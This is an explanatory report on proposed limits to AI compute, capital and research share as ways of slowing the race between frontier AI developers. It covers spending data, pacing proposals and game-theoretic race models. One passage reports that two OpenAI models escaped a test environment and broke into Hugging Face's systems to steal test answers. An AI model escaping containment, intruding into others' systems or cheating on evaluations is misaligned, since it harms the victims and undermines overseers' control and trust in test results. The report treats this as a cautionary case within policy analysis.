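# Whether Limits on Compute and Capital Would Slow the Race Between AI Developers

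## Why AI developers accumulate compute and capital, and the case for limiting them

The companies and state programmes that build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, compete largely by acquiring computing capacity and the money to pay for it. In 2026 several people who run or work for these developers began to argue that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe. One possible response is a common cap on the chips all rivals may own, the computation they may use or the money they may spend. Supporters expect a cap to weaken the pressure to race, while sceptics expect developers to race just as hard with whatever resources it doesn't limit.

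### What compute is and what developers do with it

Compute means computing capacity: the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the data centres that house the chips, and the electricity that powers them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a training run took. An H100-equivalent is a unit of hardware capacity equal to that of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

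The largest training run on public record as of July 2026 produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the run took about 5×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need about 16,000 years. A hundred thousand chips would need about two months at full speed, and longer in practice.

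Developers want compute and capital because a model's performance on its training task, such as predicting the next word, improves by a predictable amount as its training compute grows. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. In 2024, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years.

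Developers use their chips to serve customers, research capabilities and research safety. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model each time somebody gives it a question or task, and it brings in the revenue. Capability research includes the training runs that produce new models and the experiments researchers use to decide what to try in those runs. Safety research needs the same machines because finding out whether a model deceives its overseers requires running it, often many thousands of times.

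OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research had the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. The estimates do not separate safety research from capability research, which can use the same chips.

### Why they gather it years ahead

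AI developers can't buy a million chips' worth of compute at short notice. Someone first has to find a site, contract for power, put up a building and order chips from suppliers who already have more orders than they can fill. Firms sign contracts early because a developer that waits until it has the customers or the research idea may find that its rivals have booked the capacity. In August 2026, Morgan Stanley examined the filings of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon and found $1.1 trillion in promised payments for data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Together with the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, these firms had agreed to buy another $1.7 trillion of chips and other goods.

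Developers also need capital because whoever has cash or credit can sign contracts for compute first. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, so for them competing for compute largely means competing for investors. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September 2026, and Anthropic sold shares to the public that November.

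Renting also means a chip's owner and user may be different parties, even competitors. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### The scale at the end of 2026

Five American companies planned up to $828 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. These totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, but AI accounts for the surge. The 2026 figure for the four largest spenders was nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Several banks expect AI capital spending to reach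 $1 trillion in 2027, roughly what the United States spends on defence each year. Of the five companies, only Microsoft took in more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on buildings and equipment.

Commitments for later years are larger still. By the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg tally described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, some running for thirty years. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. The companies report their commitments in different ways, and part of the money is unrelated to data centres.

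How much of this capacity reaches the developers themselves is harder to know, since most do not publish it. Epoch AI worked it out from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
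| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals are wide enough that the first two could easily be in the reverse order. The figures are also a year old, and capacity changes quickly. OpenAI's grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the company planned to roughly triple its compute budget in 2026. The world's supply grows more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Leading developers' capacity has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a growing share of it, and Epoch AI expects their growth to slow towards the pace of chip production once that share becomes large.

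AI compute is very unevenly distributed between countries. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, about a third of all the compute there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

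### The pacing debate of 2026

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without stopping all development. The word came into wider use on 28 July 2026, when employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, the signatories appealed to government because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

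The statement came after two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. The essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an arrangement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that even one or two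 extra years could greatly reduce the danger if developers used them to make models behave as intended.

The US government chose something milder. On 29 September President Trump signed a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with executives of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

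- controls inside the company that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and sees that the company repairs the faults.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that it mentions no consequences for a company that falls short, and that companies can apparently pick their own evaluators. The accord limits neither the speed of development nor the amount of compute. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centres rapidly. However, 55% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month had said it would be good to slow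 AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving their own successors. He again rejected a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial"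 in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart".

### Race activity and race pressure

Slowing a race can mean reducing race activity or reducing race pressure. Race activity is how fast rivals develop AI and how much they spend on it. Race pressure is how much a developer would gain by going faster than it does now, given what its rivals do. The two often rise and fall together.

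A limit can reduce competitive activity while increasing the pressure to compete. Suppose two bakeries on a commuter street both want the early customers, so each opens a little before the other until both open at four in the morning. Opening at half past three might bring in one or two more customers, which is not worth the lost sleep, so activity is high but there is almost no pressure to open earlier. Then the town forbids opening before seven. Both bakers sleep longer, so activity has fallen, but a baker who opened at half past six would now get every passenger for the early train. The pressure to open early has therefore risen, and the rule will last only about as long as someone checks that the bakers follow it.

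Spending on chips could stay high for some time after the reason for it had weakened. Suppose two shops open at four to serve passengers on an early train. If the railway cancels the train, the shops gain nothing from opening early, but they may keep doing so for months because they have hired night staff for the year. AI companies with thirty-year leases are in a similar position. A fall in spending under a cap, in turn, would not by itself show that any company no longer wanted to get ahead.

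### The argument for caps in five premises

Governments could cap the chips a developer owns, the computation it uses, or the share of its compute that goes into capability research. These caps would work differently, but the case for each rests on the same five premises.

1. Larger holdings of compute and capital give a developer an advantage over its rivals.
2. A common cap reduces what each party gains by speeding up.
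3. Rivalry does not simply move to inputs that the cap leaves free.
4. Inspectors can count the capped thing and tell it apart from harmless things.
5. Unequal parties will accept the limit, and can answer a breach in time.

The premise about advantage draws on the scaling laws and on the behaviour of the firms, which would be unlikely to spend more than they earn on something they thought useless. But the premise concerns advantage over competitors. Compute that earns a firm money without putting it ahead of others is part of ordinary business, and capping such compute would not slow the race.

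Supporters of a common cap argue that much of the buying is defensive. If each developer buys because the others do, they could all hold half as much and keep the same relative positions. A shared limit would also remove the penalty for slowing down alone. The second premise concerns pressure, so it also requires that a further advance be worth less to a developer under the cap than without it. A common limit had the opposite effect on the bakeries. Formal models of racing give the conditions for each result.

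A developer short of chips can still hire better researchers, collect better data or look for more efficient methods. Heim and colleagues point out that scientific progress steadily lowers the compute needed for a given level of capability. The third premise is compatible with some substitution, but it is false if the other inputs replace compute so well that rivals compete as hard and as fast as before.

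Limits on compute look most promising where they only require counting chips. Heim and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, governments can deny chips to particular users, a chip's capacity is measurable, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. They also raise the possibility that a government, or an alliance of governments, could buy a large reserve of compute and adjust the overall pace of AI progress by releasing or withholding it. Counting chips does not show how they are used, since the same chip can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Internet traffic offers some evidence of use, because a cluster that serves customers needs it constantly, while one that trains a model usually reads data stored on site.

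The last premise is about politics and time. The United States has 72% of compute and China has 10%, so an equal ceiling would take far more from the United States, while equal percentage cuts would preserve China's disadvantage. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Any agreement would also have to survive the suspicion of a breakout, a secret or sudden breach meant to gain a lead before others can respond. The response window is the time others have to act before that lead becomes decisive. If six weeks is already a substantial delay between American companies, inspections that took six months to confirm a breach could do so after the race was over.

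## What exactly would be capped: chips owned, computation used, or research share

Rivals must agree on what they are limiting before they can check for a breach. A cap on compute might apply to the chips a developer holds, the computation it uses for one model, the speed at which a single system runs, the share of its chips used for capability research, or the yearly growth of its holdings. A developer could comply fully with some of these limits and still race about as hard as before.

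### One developer under five kinds of cap

Suppose a developer controls a million H100-equivalents. It uses 500,000 to serve customers, 450,000 for capability research and 50,000 for safety research. At full speed the million chips perform about 10^21 operations a second. Real workloads run slower, so the times below are minimums.

A stock cap limits how much compute a party may own or control, whatever it uses the compute for. Under a cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents, the developer has to sell, return or switch off half its chips, but it chooses which work to cut. If it stops serving customers, it can keep all 450,000 chips on capability research and improve its models as fast as before. Most companies couldn't afford to lose that revenue for long, but a state programme might. The cap also has to limit computing capacity rather than the number of chips, or the developer will replace its old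 chips with faster ones. And it has to cover rented compute, or developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would largely escape it.

A use cap limits the computation a developer may use for one activity, most often a single training run. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 took. The developer could keep all its chips and buy more. Its research chips could finish a run of the permitted size in under three days, so it could train more than a hundred such models a year, but it could no longer use all its computation to train one very large model. Its researchers would therefore look for ways to get more out of 10^26 FLOP, and they would have plenty of chips for the experiments. A model's earlier training would also have to count toward the limit. Otherwise the developer could train a finished model for another 10^26 FLOP and call that a new run.

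A cap on the rate of computation limits how many operations per second a single AI system may use. Under a cap of 10^20 per second, one system could occupy 100,000 H100s, and a developer with a million H100s could run ten such systems at once, day and night. If the cap also covered training, a run the size of Grok 4's would still be legal, but it would take at least 58 days instead of the six it would take on all million chips. A rate cap therefore restrains how fast one AI can think and act more than how capable it becomes. Inspectors would also have to decide whether ten systems that constantly exchange messages count as one.

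A research-compute cap is a use cap on everything a developer does to make its models more capable, including experiments, training runs and the AI agents that help with both. At 15%, the developer may use 150,000 chips for this, a third of the former number. The other 300,000 can serve customers or do safety research. How far progress slows depends on what else goes into research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

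software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With a third of the compute and the same labour, progress would continue at about 61% of its old speed. But AI agents now do part of the labour, and they run on the capped chips too. If agents did all the labour and their output fell in proportion to the compute, progress would drop to a third of its old speed.

A percentage cap leaves the developer a reason to keep buying chips, because it can use 15 percent of any it adds for capability research. With three million chips, it could again have 450,000 on research. If its holdings grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, as chip sales have, it would reach three million in about fourteen months. A fixed limit of 150,000 research chips would prevent the developer from expanding its research this way.

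A cap on growth in holdings limits how much compute a party may add in a given period. At 20% a year, a developer with 1 million chips may buy 200,000 more in the next twelve months, whereas growing at the pace of chip sales would have added 1.5 million. The developer can still use its existing chips as it likes, so the cap does not slow research at first. The cap also keeps competitors in the same order, since a rival with 100,000 chips may add only 20,000. Anyone who hears of the cap in advance has good reason to order as many chips as possible before it starts.

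### What the actual proposals would limit

The strictest detailed scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

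These are very low limits. The million-chip developer could reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes, and Grok 4 used about 500 times that much. Scher and colleagues prefer to err on the low side because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. Capabilities would still grow under a FLOP limit as methods improved, so the coalition would also restrict research into AI algorithms.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A hidden cluster of that size would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. The rule restricts where chips are kept rather than how many a developer owns. Coalition countries would find existing chips and move them to monitored facilities, where the chips could keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues accept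 that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

A 2023 treaty draft already included a global compute cap. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed much looser hard caps of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training limit is twice what Grok 4 used, so on the public record it would not have stopped any developer by July 2026. It would, however, block the much larger runs that developers are building towards.

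Plan A would instead limit what developers do with data centres, while letting the world go on building them. It is the central policy in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in the summer of 2026. In the scenario, a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Engineers refit data centres so that they can only run existing models, and developers have to publish all their AI research, which makes capability research less worthwhile because every rival gets the results.

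A large stock of chips becomes dangerous if such a deal collapses, because everyone could switch them to research at once. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) calls this unused compute "dry tinder" and gives it as the reason Plan A includes mutually assured compute destruction. A cap on chips owned would leave fewer to switch, but it would also take chips away from hospitals, schools and everyone else who uses AI.

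The same August post sets out what the United States could do alone. Under its compute-share option, frontier companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves about 5% for capability research. The million-chip developer would cut the number of chips it uses for capability research from 450,000 to 50,000.

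The publication rule exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. A company that counted capability research toward its safety share would pay for the chips and then have to publish results its competitors could use. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rule worked. It also identifies ways around the customer share. A company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back, so the scheme would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

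Developers can take chips for safety work from customers instead of from capability research, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions how much cutting capability research adds. Gan models one developer that can take extra safety compute from either source, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose. When development at full speed would bring a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by no more than one further percentage point. In that model, most of the reduction in risk comes from money and chips for safety, and little comes from slowing down. But the model has only one developer, so it doesn't show what happens when a company fears that a rival will make better use of a slowdown.

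*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a simpler version of the Project's idea. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for capability research. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used for customers rises from 19% to 51%. The safety and monitoring shares also rise. Anything that makes models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also improves safety.

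| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Who is bound | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Size of training runs; unmonitored clusters; some research | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; approval from 10^22; no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | A coalition led by the US and China, meant to become global | Located and gathered in monitored facilities |
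| Aguirre's hard caps | Size of training runs; rate of computation | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP a second | All developers | Stay in use below the limits |
| Plan A | AI research and the use of data centres | Tied to assessed risk, with no single compute figure | The US and China first | Stay in use, refitted to run existing models |
| August scheme (AI Futures Project) | Shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | US frontier companies | Stay with their owners and change use |
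| November cap (Larsen and Dean) | Share used for capability research | 15% in the main estimate | AI companies | Stay with their owners and change use |

None of these schemes sets a simple cap on the stock of chips a developer may own. Their designers mostly want to slow capability research without stopping people from using AI, and a stock cap is a blunt way to do that. Under all of these schemes, developers would still have reason to buy chips, if only to serve customers, and under a percentage cap more chips would also allow more research. Slowing the rush for data centres and capital would require stock caps, growth caps or limits on money.

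### Local votes against data centres

American voters have begun to restrict the stock of compute directly, for reasons that have little to do with the race. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

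These votes decide where a developer may build but don't limit its total capacity, so it can look for land in the next county or rent from someone who already has a building. If enough places refuse, construction will slow and sites will cost more, which would act as a rough cap on growth. That cap would bind only builders in the United States and would favour companies that already have data centres. It also wouldn't assure developers that their rivals will hold back too.

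### Waiting periods and safety conditions

Amodei would slow developers by tying rules to what a model can do and how safe it is. He proposes a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The government could also block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

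Under the waiting period, the million-chip developer keeps all 450,000 capability chips and may train a model of any size, but its researchers have to write their code and plan their experiments with the previous model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) works out one version in detail. The developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would begin at ten days and might rise to ninety. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

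The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. It disagrees with Amodei about the blocks and about how much a country can achieve alone. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the danger very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would have to be international. Unlike Amodei, Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a deal.

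A safety case is a developer's argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. In safety-case-based pacing, outside auditors judge the argument, and the developer has to stop if they find it unconvincing. In August, the AI Futures Project thought a good version of this system would be the best regime of all. It would reward developers for choosing safer methods, such as training models whose reasoning people can read, whereas a fixed cap on research's share of compute would slow careful and careless companies alike. Such a cap would also gain most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research.

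But even then the Project warned that the system would need long preparation and competent assessors. By the end of November, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) had concluded that nobody was ready to run it, because no one knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they could end up approving whatever the companies wanted to do.

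Westover also thinks that blocks come too late. A developer that stops only when it is close to danger has to trust both its estimate of where the danger begins and its ability to stop in time. Meanwhile, others can steal its discoveries and use them, even if it never releases a dangerous model. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop once things become dangerous, whereas everyone can see what a company gives up by slowing down now.

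Safety conditions could in principle lead developers to compete on safety, since the one with the best safety case would get to move first. But they also let every developer work as fast as it can until an auditor objects, and no developer knows when its competitors will have to stop. A compute cap restrains everyone from the same day. It is cruder, because it slows work that may be perfectly safe, but rivals can judge compliance by a number.

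As stopgaps, Westover suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a severe limit on the compute that companies buy for that research. The limit would be either zero or 10% of a company's total compute spending at the end of 2026. This sum would be fixed, so it would not grow with the company's data centres as a 15% share of its compute would.

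### How much delay each rule would buy

The Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several of these rules. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% research-compute cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a very fast run of advances that might follow once AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Lifland gives separate figures for when AI fully automates AI research and when it can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

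| Rule | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% research-compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
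| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The waiting period gains little time because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Anthropic's training delay gains even less because the company's other research continued throughout, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If the model is roughly right, a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain much less than that, and a 15% cap would only just reach one year.

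All these numbers come from one model, whose makers favour compute caps, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are also medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The ranking of the rules seems more reliable than the number of days, because a deep cut in research chips slows work from the first week, while a short wait leaves most of it unaffected.

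How well the ranking holds up depends on what is driving progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. That estimate would favour rules about which models researchers may use. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Once he counts that extra compute, AI's share falls below half, which makes a cap on research compute look more effective.

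A cap would also slow developers immediately, whereas a waiting period would matter most once AI does nearly all the research and each new model is much better than the last, because using an old model would then be a serious handicap. Two members of the Project, posting as elifland and romeo (2026) in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps as "similarly good or slightly better" and would ideally have both. They consider the difference small enough that campaigners should push for whichever is politically easier. Waiting periods would still require tracking compute, because a developer could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips, as Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

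In December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that combines the two. From April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model in that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). It covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The percentage and the length of the wait are still blank. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it and hope it might gain a year at best.

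They also point out that both limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Methods have probably improved enough that a new model just under that threshold could beat the larger, older model that the waiting period would otherwise force researchers to use. The company could then obey the waiting period and hardly slow down.

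## What drives a race: the prize, the shared danger and the fear of a rival

Companies' reasons for racing affect how hard they would look for gaps in a law like California's. Developers have at least three reasons to go faster than they would if they all decided together. First, whoever arrives first may win a prize, such as a market or a military advantage. Second, a developer that goes fast bears only part of the danger it creates, so it has less reason to be careful. Economists would call the danger to others a hazard externality. Third, a developer may fear what a rival would do with a lead.

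The prize, the shared danger and the fear of a rival can all affect one company at once. Basu reports that in September 2026, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei also worries about rivals, in his case authoritarian states.

A limit on compute that applies to every developer doesn't shrink the prize. It can restrict the harm developers do to others, but it doesn't make them care about that harm. It is more likely to reduce the fear of a rival, because a developer has less to worry about if it can see that its rival is bound too.

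### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much later work starts from. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

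A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore covers both the lost prize and any fear of the winner.

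Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But one time in n it would have won anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). This gives

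probability of disaster = 1 − μ/(en), if μ is smaller than en, and zero otherwise.

When μ = 1 and enmity (e) is 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the danger disappears, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

Money and other resources enter this model through capability. Armstrong and colleagues do not study a cap, but their formula suggests that one could backfire. If a cap brought the teams closer together, so that μ fell from 1 to 0.5, the probability of disaster with two hostile teams would rise from 50% to 75%. When rivals are nearly level, a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins. However, the model does not include time, so it leaves out the main benefit that supporters of caps hope for, which is more time to make AI safer.

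Lowering enmity helps in every version of the model, and it doesn't require anyone to track chips. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner must donate half its prize, and every developer values a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar it keeps. Enmity then effectively falls to 0.625, and the probability of disaster in the two-team example drops from 50% to 20%. The clause would be hard to enforce, because a winner with that much power might be able to obstruct the courts.

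### How much of the race is due to the prize

The enmity term in the Armstrong model doesn't separate the prize from the other causes of racing, and the model doesn't show how long development takes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to do both. It models three developers going from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. In the model, developers that race devote 50%, take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share that was best for the three jointly, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

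Waiting reduces danger in this model because safety researchers learn something every month. A developer agrees to another month only if the month removes enough danger to be worth it. Under a common rule, the month needs to cut the total hazard by just 0.25%, which covers the cost of getting the benefits later. (A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to roughly an 11% chance of catastrophe.) A developer deciding alone demands far more:

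required cut = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month.

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The first term is three times as large as under the common rule because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. In the second term, which comes from the prize, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With these values, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

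Gan then removes the prize and the externality separately. In the first case, speed no longer affects who wins the prize, and in the second, each developer counts all the danger its own research adds.

| Situation | Research share | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Externality removed, prize kept | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
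| Prize removed, externality kept | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it after the externality closes only the remaining 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters so much because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, and the prize is by far the largest gain.

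The split also depends on how dangerous AI is. When full speed carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause.

These percentages are weak evidence about actual companies. Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on research, then adjusts the strength of the prize until three self-interested developers would choose that share. The estimate of the prize therefore includes everything that discounting and the externality can't explain, even if developers actually race because they fear each other or think the danger is small. If the risk from a full-speed race is below about 11.8%, discounting and the externality alone push developers past 50% in the model, even with no prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to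 10%, though Gan argues that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

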